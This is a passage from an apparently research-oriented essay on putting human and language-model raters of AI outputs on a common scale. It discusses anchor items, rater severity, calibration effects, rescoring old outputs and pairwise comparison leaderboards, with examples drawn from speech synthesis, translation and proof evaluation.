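| 93 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 |

The top 11 sources form 55 pairs. Scores differed significantly for only two of these pairs when listeners heard all 187 sources, but for 25 pairs when they heard 23 or fewer. Having more ratings per source doesn't explain the whole increase, because the test of 93 sources had fewer than half as many per source as the original test and still found 11 differences. The correction for multiple comparisons may explain some of it, if it was stricter in the tests with more sources.

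One system from 2011 lost 1.28 points between the original test and the test of only the top 11, where it came last. In the original test, nobody gave any sample from those 11 a score of 1, but many listeners did when they heard only those 11. Some of the best sources kept their scores or gained slightly, which looks more like listeners stretching their scores across the scale than like a harsher group of listeners, who would have lowered every score.

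The stretching was incomplete. Even in the smallest test, listeners used high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. An analyst therefore can't undo the effect by assuming that listeners always spread their scores over the full range.

Older systems can also lose points when better ones are added to the test. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) retested leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern ones. The older systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013. Their order stayed the same, according to Cooper and Yamagishi, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

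If an evaluator had used those older voices as anchors, with their 2013 scores as consensus values, the new listeners would have looked one point too harsh. The correction would have added a point to all their scores, raising a modern voice from 4.3 to 5.3 on a five-point scale.

The retest alone can't show whether the new listeners were harsher or whether the modern voices made the old ones sound worse. In later experiments, the same researchers found that the presence of either better or worse systems affected scores, according to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*. They suggested using MUSHRA until someone develops a better method. But Zielinski and colleagues had already shown that MUSHRA scores also depend on the other samples, so switching is only a partial solution.

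Published scores for Google's Tacotron 2 suggest the same problem. The system scored 4.53 for naturalness in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing these figures directly is "not at all valid", because the listeners, sentences, training data and system configurations all differed. The decline is consistent with stronger competition in later tests, but it doesn't prove that competition was the cause.

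Keeping weak anchors in every test helps to hold the range steady from one test to the next, but it also pushes the best systems' scores closer together. *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) describes how two baseline systems in that challenge scored so low that they compressed the scale for the best entries. The organisers therefore ran a separate MUSHRA test of the top three or four. Developers could similarly use a broad test with old anchors to measure progress and a narrow one to rank the best systems.

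In *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (2025), Cooper writes that there is "abundant evidence" that mean opinion score tests have become saturated, and that researchers cannot pool scores from separate tests. One remedy she describes is to test systems on the sentences where their recordings differ most acoustically. This makes differences easier to hear, but the resulting averages may exaggerate how much the systems differ in ordinary use.

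### Does severity stay the same as quality rises?

Even if raters keep a steady scale, a correction measured on weak anchors may be wrong for strong outputs. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MOS-Bias*, found an example in the ratings from the original test of 187 sources. Women gave lower scores than men on average, 2.89 compared with 2.99, but the size of the gap depended on the quality of the speech:

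| Average score of the sample | Men's average minus women's |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.167 |
| 2–3 | 0.124 |
| 3–4 | 0.097 |
| 4–5 | 0.030 |

Suppose an evaluator measured a gap of about 0.15 points on samples from the two lowest bands and added it to all the women's scores. In the top band, where the women's scores were only about 0.03 points below the men's, the women would then appear 0.12 points more lenient, a difference four times as large in the opposite direction.

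Ren and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the small gap between men's and women's ratings of the best speech. Men and women may really agree more about excellent speech, or the upper limit of the rating scale may leave no room for disagreement. The researchers conclude that no single fixed correction can remove the bias.

A many-facet Rasch model with one severity value for each group would not fit well either. It can account for the gap in points between groups shrinking near the top of the scale, but it predicts that the gap also shrinks near the bottom, where the observed gap was largest.

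A straight line does much better. If each band's midpoint represents its samples, a line through the two lowest bands predicts gaps of 0.081 and 0.038 in the two highest, where the observed gaps were 0.097 and 0.030. The women's scores were also slightly more spread out than the men's, so the two groups may differ mainly in how they use the scale rather than in severity.

This is encouraging for extrapolation, but the averages come from more than 39,000 ratings. A line fitted to one rater's scores for a few dozen anchors would be far less precise. The gap is also small compared with the differences between individual listeners, which Rosenberg and Ramabhadran found could exceed two points. An individual's severity may not follow the same pattern as the difference between two large groups.

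### Human work as the top anchor

Evaluators can no longer assume that human translations are the best, but they often treat human work as the top of the scale. One of Meta's corrections fixed the score of professional human translations at 4.687 in every language, and MUSHRA treats the original recording as the best possible version.

In some of WMT's evaluations, experts mark errors in a human reference translation as well as in the competing systems' translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles the results. The human translation came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024, when it ranked second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish. English–German had two human translations that year, which ranked sixth and ninth of 19. In the 2025 evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues found human translations in the winning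 group for only six of 15 language pairs.

Kim and colleagues compare ranks because raters, guidelines and subject matter changed from year to year, so scores can't be compared across years. But a human translation can fall in rank either because the systems got better or because the translator was worse, and the quality of the human translations did vary. Experts found at least one error in 19% of the English–Spanish reference segments from 2024, but in 87% of the Chinese–English ones from 2023, when the human translation ranked 12th of 16.

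Suppose the human translations deserve 4.7 in one language and 4.2 in another, and raters in both languages score them accurately. An evaluator who assumes that all human translations deserve 4.7 will conclude that the second group of raters is half a point too harsh. The correction will raise every system's score in that language by half a point.

However, an anchor doesn't have to be the best output in the test. A human translation with a carefully measured consensus score is still useful, whether that score is a 5 or a 3. A translation doesn't necessarily deserve the top score because a person wrote it.

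It is less clear that speech synthesis has passed human performance. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe synthetic speech as often indistinguishable from human speech and argue that current evaluation practices are increasingly inadequate. In a test reported in *MultiVox* (2025), however, with 100 questions that depended on cues such as the speaker's emotion, ten expert raters gave professional voice actors 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.3 for a commercial system from ElevenLabs and 2.1 for CosyVoice, an open one. A human recording can still be a good top anchor for expressive speech, even if it no longer stands out when the task is to read a plain sentence.

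People can sometimes create a better anchor by improving the best machine output. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a language model to rank the 2026 WMT entries. Human-corrected machine translations placed first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for human translations from scratch.

This evidence is limited because a language-model judge may favour wording that stays close to the source, as corrected machine translation tends to do. The paper leaves the question to WMT's human evaluation.

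WMT has already moved away from using translations written from scratch as references for automatic scoring. In its 2026 automatic evaluation task, any reference is machine output that people have corrected or an automatic process has selected and reviewed.

A new top anchor also needs a consensus value on the old scale. Suppose ten raters score it along with the old anchors at 1 and 3, and each rater's line has an error of 0.45 at the new anchor's level. If those errors are independent, the average has an error of about 0.14. But if all ten raters become stricter near the top in the same way, averaging won't remove the resulting error, and every later correction that uses the new anchor will include it.

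### Rescoring old outputs

Educational testing has another way to connect old and new scores. If an exam board reuses an essay question and the average score rises, the students may have written better essays, or the new raters may be more lenient. In *trend scoring*, the new raters also score a sample of the old essays, so the board can separate a change in raters from a change in students.

The same method works for AI outputs. In this example, a developer has replaced both its system and its raters since the last evaluation:

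| | Old system's outputs | New system's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old raters | 3.8 | – |
| New raters | 3.4 | 4.0 |

On the new raters' scale, the new system is 0.6 points better than the old one. The new raters gave it an average of 4.0 and gave the old outputs 3.4, which is 0.4 points less than the old raters had given the same outputs. Comparing the original averages, 3.8 and 4.0, would therefore understate the improvement as 0.2 points.

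That comparison needs no extrapolation, even if every new output is better than every old one, because the same people scored both. The developer has to extrapolate only to estimate what the old raters would have given the new system. Adding the 0.4 points gives 4.4, but this assumes that the new raters are harsher than the old ones by the same amount on strong outputs as on weaker ones. If the two groups would give strong outputs the same scores, the right answer is 4.0.

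In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) describe how this works in a licensing exam for new educators. The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and seven that require written answers. They took about 500 people's written answers from an earlier sitting, mixed them with the new ones, and had the current raters score them all in the same way.

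Liao and colleagues then tested some shortcuts. Assuming the raters' standards had not changed produced large errors. Linking the two sittings through the multiple-choice questions alone produced an error of more than half a point on a test of about 114 points. Having one person rescore each old answer worked almost as well as having two, although the converted scores tended to be too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. Because the study used full rescoring as the benchmark, it measured how closely the shortcuts match full rescoring, not how accurate full rescoring is.

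### What rescoring still assumes

Trend scoring assumes that the quality of the old outputs has not changed. That is usually a safe assumption for a translation or a voice recording, but less so for advice about software, which may have been right a year ago and be wrong now. New raters would correctly give the outdated advice lower scores, and the analyst would mistake this for harshness.

The method also combines changes in the raters with changes in context. In the example, the new raters may have given the old outputs 3.4 partly because they saw them beside better ones. To separate these effects, the developer could ask some of the new raters to score the old outputs without the better ones, in the same mix as in the original evaluation. If their average is 3.7, a reasonable estimate is that the new raters are 0.1 points harsher and that the presence of better outputs accounts for the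 other 0.3. This check matters most if the developer wants to correct scores from evaluations that contained no old outputs.

Each new rater should score both old and new outputs. If some raters score only the old ones and others only the new ones, a difference between the two groups of raters will look like progress. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, warn that the usual confidence interval for a test leaves out variation from the choice of raters and from changes in individual raters over time. Rescoring old outputs once a year is therefore not enough.

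Another error arises if evaluators rescore only the old outputs with the highest scores, chosen because they are closest in quality to the new ones. Some of those outputs scored well partly by luck, so their average will tend to fall when other raters score them. Suppose scores average 3.0, and two raters' scores of the same output correlate at 0.6. Old outputs that originally got 4.5 will then average only about 3.9 when rescored (3.0 + 0.6 × 1.5), even if the new raters are exactly as severe as the old ones. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the new raters are 0.6 points harsher.

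*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that this kind of selection can make unchanged raters look harsher or more lenient, depending on which scores the sample overrepresents. Its solution uses outputs that two people scored in the original round. The analyst takes all outputs with a particular first score, such as 4.5, and compares their second original scores with their new ones. If the second original scores average 3.9 and the new scores average 3.7, the new raters are about 0.2 points harsher, not the 0.8 points found by comparing 3.7 with 4.5. If the original round had only one score per output, a random sample of all the old outputs is safer than a sample of the best.

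Unlike exam boards, AI developers can often run an old system again. If the tasks have become harder, as WMT's did in 2025, developers can run the old system on the new tasks, and raters can score its outputs alongside those of the new system. Raters also can't have seen these fresh outputs before.

This resembles what testing researchers call an equivalent-groups design, which compares scores from groups of people who should be equally able. In *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, Kim, Walker and McHale (2008) found that this design and rescoring old answers led to similar error. For an AI system, the groups are equivalent only if the developer has kept the same version and runs it with the same settings. Otherwise, the old system may have improved too, and the comparison would then understate how much better the new one is.

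## Can raters be calibrated for a kind of output none of them has seen?

AI systems now produce kinds of work that few people have ever scored, such as proofs of open research problems and long reports by teams of agents. A rater new to such work may be able to tell that one report is better than another but not whether the better one deserves a 4 or a 6, because she has seen no comparable work. Per-rater corrections can help in that case, but they can't make up for a rater's inability to tell which report is better.

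### Agreement without information

Suppose raters A and B can't follow a set of proofs and score them at random. A gives 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and B gives 3, 4 or 5. The analyst adds a point to A's scores and subtracts one from B's, so that both average 3. This raises the chance that they give a proof the same score from one in nine to one in three, and reduces their average difference from 2 points to 0.9. But the corrected scores still contain no information about the proofs, because neither rater's scores depended on them.

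Adding raters makes the result look more trustworthy. If a hundred raters score at random, every proof averages close to 3, and the small standard errors make all the systems look equally good.

A shift based on anchor items has the same weakness, because it uses only a rater's average. If the consensus values average 3, the analyst again adds one point to A's scores and subtracts one from B's. Before computing any shift, the analyst should check that each rater's anchor scores rise with the consensus values, because the scores of someone rating at random won't.

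*Too Late to Prune* (2026) describes nearly the opposite case. Four raters scored 148 submissions of creative proposals from teams, some of which had used generative AI. Rater A's scores averaged 3.05 and Rater D's 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that counts differences in level as disagreement, was close to zero, as it would be for random scores. But the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams had done better. A correction for severity could remove the differences in level and leave this partial agreement, but it would not change the teams' averages, because all four raters scored every submission.

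### How far experts agree on research-level work

Research ideas are a hard case because, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, experts score them before anyone has run the proposed experiments. Several papers reuse one collection of 98 ideas about language processing, half by people and half by AI, with 228 expert ratings in total and two for most ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) repeatedly split each idea's ratings at random into two groups and found that the groups' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. Under the standard formula for predicting reliability from the number of raters, an average score with a reliability of 0.8 would require about 11 experts per idea for novelty and 29 for feasibility.

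On the collection's 10-point novelty scale, two experts gave an idea the same score 19.6% of the time and came within a point of each other 49.1% of the time, according to *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026). Two people picking at random from five neighbouring scores would agree about as often (20% and 52%). The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.262, so they did share some view of novelty. Differences in severity may have hidden further agreement, since different people reviewed different ideas.

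Agreement was higher in *InsightPro* (2026), where three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas from 12 fields. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The experts agreed least on soundness, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them even less on it than they did with each other. The ideas came from six systems, and differences in quality between the systems may have made the ideas easier to rank.

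Some of what seems to be poor discernment comes from incomplete reading. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two experts compared mostly AI-generated ideas with the most relevant earlier papers and sorted them into three levels of novelty, with a kappa of 0.64. In four of eight disagreements, one expert had overlooked details in a paper. More time or better search tools could fix such errors, but a scale correction could not.

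Experts tend to agree more when a question has an answer they can check. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people graded AI answers to 18 questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged individual comments from AI-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. For long AI research reports, *DRBench Pro* (2026) had experts check whether a report contained a particular required point, while *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts choose the better of two reports.

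| AI-written work | Agreement on a narrow question | Agreement on a broader judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Is the end result correct? 93.7% | How much mathematical insight? 68.9% |
| Comments on papers | Is the comment correct? 87.6% | How significant is it? 59.3% |
| Long reports | Does it contain this point? Kappa 0.84 | Which report is better? Kappa 0.43 |

The gap for comments on papers is partly an artefact, because correctness had two possible answers and significance had three. Kappa, which corrects for this, was still higher for correctness (0.47) than for significance (0.22). For comments by human reviewers, however, it was lower for correctness (0.12) than for significance (0.34). This can happen when experts call nearly everything correct, because kappa then attributes most of their agreement to chance.

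Graders can also disagree about mathematics. The *IMProofBench* graders agreed only 66.7% of the time on whether an answer contained incorrect logic, and their overall grades from 0 to 3 matched in 56.2% of comparisons. The benchmark's usual graders would probably grade more reliably because they know their own questions better.

Published agreement can also depend on how a study handled disagreements. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts graded AI proofs, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle any disagreement. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic graders from 39 AI solutions to unpublished research problems, which two or three mathematicians had refereed. It kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That is sensible for testing an automatic grader, but the discarded cases are the most important ones for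 learning how well human raters can judge such proofs.

### Building a scale during the work

Raters who have discernment but no scale have to build one as they go. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, call this process calibration. At the start of a series, a judge doesn't know how good or bad the rest will be. If she gives the first proof the top score and the next is much better, she has to give both the same score. To avoid this, she holds back the extreme scores at first. Good work therefore scores lower at the start of a series than it would later, and poor work scores higher.

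In range-frequency theory, a score depends on the items a rater has seen, whereas calibration depends on those she expects to see. *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (2012) tested this with 41 judges who rated the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 who expected only that performance, 57% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of the 20 who expected a series. No judge had seen an earlier performance, so earlier items can't explain the difference. The groups were small, though, and a 95% interval for the 32-point difference runs from about 4 to 61 points.

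Unkelbach and Memmert also describe experiments with videos of oral exams. Good performances got an A 11.5% of the time in fifth position and never in first. Poor ones got an F 30.6% of the time in fifth position and 22.4% in first. Both university professors and students showed the effect. In *Calibration processes in a serial talent test*, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2013) had 30 people rate performances in different orders and found that the bias lasted for about the first nine performances.

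In *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?*, Zorn and Unkelbach (2023) compare calibration with contrast, the tendency to judge an item against others the rater has just seen. Both could explain why a good exam scores higher when graded fifth than when graded first. Contrast could do so because the earlier exams may have been worse. Only calibration can affect the first item, because contrast within a series needs an earlier one. Once a rater has settled on a scale, changing the item just before a report should still affect the report's score under contrast, but not under calibration.

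Unkelbach and Memmert also discuss a related explanation, that judges compare the first item with similar ones in memory. Someone who has never read an AI-written proof has no such memories, so she may instead compare it with published human proofs, which have been edited and reviewed. That would make the first few AI proofs look worse than they are, whether or not she is avoiding extreme scores.

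Other order effects can run in different directions. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, ratings of randomly ordered short stories became more positive over two weeks, which would raise scores for good and poor work alike. In *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found that judges on a baking show favoured the first dish they tasted. This is weak evidence against calibration, because the judges were ranking a complete set of dishes, and Unkelbach and Memmert expect little calibration bias when people judge only after seeing everything.

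### The first ratings of a new model

If the calibration account is right, early ratings of an excellent new model will be too low. Suppose 60% of its reports deserve a 5 out of 5 and the rest deserve a 3, but raters give a 4 to half of the reports that deserve a 5 during their first nine ratings. The model's average score is 3.9 during those ratings and 4.2 afterward, so it appears to improve by 0.3 points even though only the raters' scoring has changed.

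This lowers the overall average of a rater who scores 200 short answers by only about 0.01, but it lowers the average of an expert who has time for nine long reports by the full 0.3. Experts on research-level work often score only a few items, so an entire evaluation may fall within this early period. Giving each rater a different random order, with all the systems mixed together, at least keeps one system from getting all the early ratings.

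Evaluators should be especially careful about putting anchors first. Suppose two anchors deserve a 1 and a 5, but a rater gives them a 2 and a 4 because she is saving the ends of the scale for more extreme outputs. A straight-line correction will double the differences between her later scores, even if she is using the whole scale properly by then.

These predictions go somewhat beyond the evidence. The experiments used short videos of familiar activities, and raters may need more than nine examples of something they have never seen. Unkelbach and Memmert expect the bias to grow with uncertainty, series length and the stakes, all of which may be high when a developer evaluates a new frontier model.

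### What a preview of the range can do

Showing raters the range in advance should remove the need to hold back. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, tested this with handball coaches who each graded 20 videos of children, either dribbling a ball or doing gymnastics. Half of the coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. Combining the two activities, this is how often coaches used the best or worst grade:

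| | First ten videos | Last ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Preview | 9.3% | 8.2% |

The preview seems to have worked, but extreme grades were rare. Only seven of the 280 early grades given without a preview were extreme. When the researchers also counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme, the early avoidance of extreme grades disappeared for gymnastics.

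The method assumes that the new performances fall within the old range. If the previewed items range in quality from 20 to 60, a rater who relies on the preview would give new outputs of quality 70 and 80 the same top score. Fasold and colleagues considered performances above the previewed range unlikely in yearly talent tests, because outstanding children turn up every year, but such outputs are much more likely with a new AI system.

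Evaluators could build the preview from the new system's own outputs. But three experienced coaches chose the best and worst videos for the experiment, and evaluators may have nobody who can do that for a new kind of work. They could instead let raters skim twenty random outputs before scoring any. This would give raters a rough idea of the range without anyone having to identify the best, although Fasold and colleagues did not test random previews. If the set is short, raters can also read everything before scoring any of it.

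None of this helps a rater who can't tell a sound proof from a faulty one. After a preview she may use the whole scale with more confidence, which would give her mistakes more influence on the average score.

### Why old anchors may mislead

No earlier round of trusted raters has supplied consensus values for a new kind of output. The current raters' average can replace them, but it can't reveal an error the whole group shares, such as mistaking length for depth.

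Measuring a rater's severity on familiar work, such as summaries, and applying the same shift to a new kind of work assumes that she is equally severe on both, which may well be false. This is in addition to the assumption about how she uses her scale that is already needed to extrapolate from weak summaries to strong ones. A rater may be harsh on summaries because she catches errors that others miss, yet generous to proofs because she can't follow them and gives them the benefit of the doubt. The correction would then raise proof scores that were already too high. Even on the same recordings, the gap between Zhang and Esposito's two interview reviewers depended heavily on the criterion.

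How much severity has to carry over is easy to work out. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on both kinds of work, and ρ is the correlation between a rater's severity on one and on the other. If the analyst subtracts the old severity from the new, the typical error that remains is 0.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)). Multiplying the shift by ρ before applying it reduces the error to 0.5 × √(1 − ρ²):

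| Correlation (ρ) | Error after the full shift | Error after the reduced shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Without any correction the error is 0.50, so the full shift helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. The threshold is higher in practice, because the analyst has to estimate the old severity from a limited number of anchors. The reduced shift is safer, but it depends on the correlation, which nobody knows for a new kind of work.

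### Substitutes for consensus values

Evaluators can sometimes find out how good an output was without asking raters, but each method measures only part of what they usually want to know.

Evaluators can compare a research idea's score with the results once someone runs the experiments. This takes months, and a good idea can fail because of poor execution or bad luck. Evaluators should also randomly choose which ideas to test, because if they test only those with high scores, they won't learn whether the low scores were deserved.

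Evaluators can test raters on an unfamiliar kind of report by planting an error in a copy, which they then know is worse than the original. If half of the raters score each version, the difference between the average scores measures how well the raters as a group notice the error, even if nobody knows what score the original deserves. With 20 raters per version and a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of that difference is about 0.32 points, so evaluators would need several such reports for a precise estimate.

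*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how much easier scoring is with an answer key. Language models judged whether AI-written reviews had found errors planted in scientific papers, and their decisions correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When the models judged, without a key, whether other criticisms of unaltered papers were valid, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58.

Planted errors are limited to the kinds of mistake evaluators can think of. A mathematician who notices a reversed inequality may still miss a subtle false assumption, and a new system may fail in ways that neither she nor the evaluator has seen. Planting an error also doesn't establish how many points a rater should deduct for it.

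If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but after that they don't need to vote on whether the proof is correct. Two correct proofs can still deserve very different scores for the theorem's importance and the proof's clarity, which the check doesn't measure.

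*QED* (2026) separates correctness from significance when evaluating AI proofs of open problems written in ordinary mathematical language. A language model checked 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. Mathematicians confirmed that all 17 were correct, and the researchers asked them separately how significant the results were. Because the sample is so small, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16%. The check is therefore weaker than a formal one, but it can save experts from reading many bad proofs.

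Raters can compare any output with no output at all, which gives the scale a fixed zero. The First Proof project tests AI systems on results from mathematicians' own research (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). For its third batch, in October 2026, two or three referees scored each solution from −1 to 1 for correctness. A blank submission got 0, and a wrong proof could score below 0. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this accounts for the effort of reading the proof.

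A score below zero means the referee would rather have received nothing, which a referee can judge without any experience of AI proofs. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), one system, ProofCouncil, scored at least 0.5 on nine of the ten problems, while another declined five problems and got 0 on each. But the zero point doesn't show how much better a complete proof is than a nearly complete one. It also doesn't make scores from the third batch comparable with those from the second, because the two batches had different problems and scoring rules.

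### A test that anchors should pass

Even when the evaluator knows which anchors are good, the raters may not be able to tell. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, checked this for language models that score answers from 1 to 5. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and gave four small open models one correct and one incorrect answer to each, first without the answer key and then with it:

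| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| With the key | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

Guerra and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with terms for each language model's severity and for how strongly its scores depended on quality. The estimates were stable by all the usual diagnostics. Those diagnostics would look just as good if the scores measured something other than correctness, so the researchers recommend a separate check against answers of known quality.

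They defined their scale using anchor scores given *with* the key, placing correct answers at +1.5 and incorrect ones at −1.5, but the language models scored all the other answers without the key. If a straight line replaced the full statistical model, correct answers scored without the key would be at +0.60 and incorrect ones at −0.85, so a real gap of 3 units would look like 1.45. Meta's English-only anchors risked the same kind of mismatch.

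The language models in this test had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and current frontier models would probably do much better on the same questions. The check is still worth copying for human raters on harder work. Before using anchors to define a scale, evaluators can have raters score them without the key, under the same conditions as the real outputs. If a rater's scores for good and bad anchors barely differ, the evaluator should replace her or give her better tools rather than correct her scores. Evaluators should look at each rater separately, because a pooled gap of 1.59 could come from two raters who see the difference clearly and two who don't see it at all.

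### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether anchors from familiar work improve scores for a kind of output that the raters have never seen. Such an experiment is possible because the output only has to be new to the raters, and the evaluator can already know its quality from other evidence. For example, an evaluator could take AI proofs that a computer has checked, plant subtle errors in some of them, and ask mathematicians who have never graded AI proofs to score them.

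All the raters would first score familiar anchors, such as student proofs. A random half would then skim a sample of the AI proofs before everyone scores the same 30 AI proofs, with a different random order for each rater. The scores would show whether raters can tell sound proofs from faulty ones. Comparing the first ten scores from raters who skimmed and raters who didn't would show whether skimming helped them use the ends of the scale.

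The main result would be the correlation between raters' severity on the student proofs and their severity on the AI proofs. If it were well above 0.5, evaluators could reasonably use old anchors for new work, at least in mathematics. With 40 raters, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be convincing, because its 95% interval would be about 0.65 to 0.89. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the interval would be about 0.22 to 0.70, and evaluators still wouldn't know whether the correction helps or hurts.

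## Do direct comparisons avoid the need for a common scale?

Anchor items, gold examples and rater-effect models are all meant to put raters' scores on one scale. An evaluator can avoid much of that work by asking a rater which of two outputs is better.

Suppose Rater A would give output X a 4 and output Y a 3, while Rater B, who is one point harsher, would give them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer X. In the additive model, a rater's severity lowers both scores equally, so it cancels out of the difference:

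(quality of X − severity) − (quality of Y − severity) = quality of X − quality of Y

Like ranks, direct comparisons remove any difference in how raters use the scale that preserves order. The evaluator doesn't need consensus values or an estimate of each rater's severity. But a rater has to read two outputs to make one choice.

### Preferences that do not cancel

Some raters favour whichever output they see first. Suppose X is 0.5 logits better than Y, and a rater's bias adds another 0.5 logits to whichever output comes first. She picks X 73% of the time when it comes first but only 50% of the time when it comes second. If X always came first, the evaluator would estimate its lead at 1 logit, twice the true value. Showing the pair equally often in both orders gives an average of 62%, almost exactly what a lead of 0.5 logits should produce.

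*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a precaution in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark judged by a language model. The model compares each pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped the second time. A human rater might remember the pair, so it seems better to give the reversed order to someone else.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for raters' preferences about length or style, because these stay the same in either position. If raters like long answers and one system writes longer ones, more comparisons only make the evaluator more certain of an inflated lead. Katoch and colleagues included a term for length in their statistical model, but this can overcorrect, since some long answers are better because they are more complete.

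Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a rater who calls many ties makes the systems look closer but doesn't favour either. If the evaluator reports how often one side "wins or ties", calling many ties raises that side's figure.

### Strength without a zero

The standard way to turn choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, and the difference between two strengths is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other:

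log[P(X beats Y) / P(Y beats X)] = strength of X − strength of Y

This is close to the original Rasch model, with a rival system in place of the exam question.

As in that model, only differences between scores count, so a leaderboard has to choose a zero point, usually by giving one system a fixed score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, gives human professionals' work a score of 1,000. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

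The best AI agent in the first evaluation, Manus, scored 509, which was 491 points below the professional. That gap implies odds of about 17 to 1 in the professional's favour, so Manus should win about 6% of the time. But evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's on only 2.5% of projects, which shows that a single strength score per system doesn't always predict the results of every pairing.

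An Elo score also can't show whether a system is good in absolute terms. If every system on a leaderboard improved by the same amount, their scores would stay the same.

### The cost of a lopsided match

When there are many systems, comparing every pair takes too much work, so evaluators often compare each system with a single anchor model. The anchor's outputs then serve much the same purpose as anchor items, and if the anchor is badly chosen, most of the comparisons provide little information.

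If a system wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of its estimated log-odds is about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)):

| Win rate against the anchor | Standard error with 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 278 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 2,525 |

The cost is the same if the anchor is too strong and the system wins only 10% or 1% of the time.

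Suppose one strong system beats a weak anchor 99 times out of 100 and another beats it 98 times. The estimated gap between them is 0.70 logits, but its standard error is 1.23, so the result hardly shows which system is better. If the two systems were compared directly 100 times, a gap of 0.70 logits would appear as a win rate of about 67%, and the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.21 logits.

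### Twenty-two anchors on one benchmark

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how rankings change when models are compared only with an anchor. Five language models judged the answers of 22 models to the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, covering all 231 possible pairs, for about 866,000 comparisons in total. They then took each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor, ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor, and checked the result against the ranking from all pairs.

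They also checked it against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. For one judge, DeepSeek-V3, their correlations correspond to roughly these numbers of pairs in the wrong order:

| Anchor | Its level among the 22 | Pairs that differ from the all-pairs ranking | Pairs that differ from the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | strongest | 21 | 78 |
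| Gemma 3 27B | middling | 5 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | weak | 20 | 64 |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to compare the other models with one another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge's verdicts on them against the anchor differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for the best anchor, o3 Mini.

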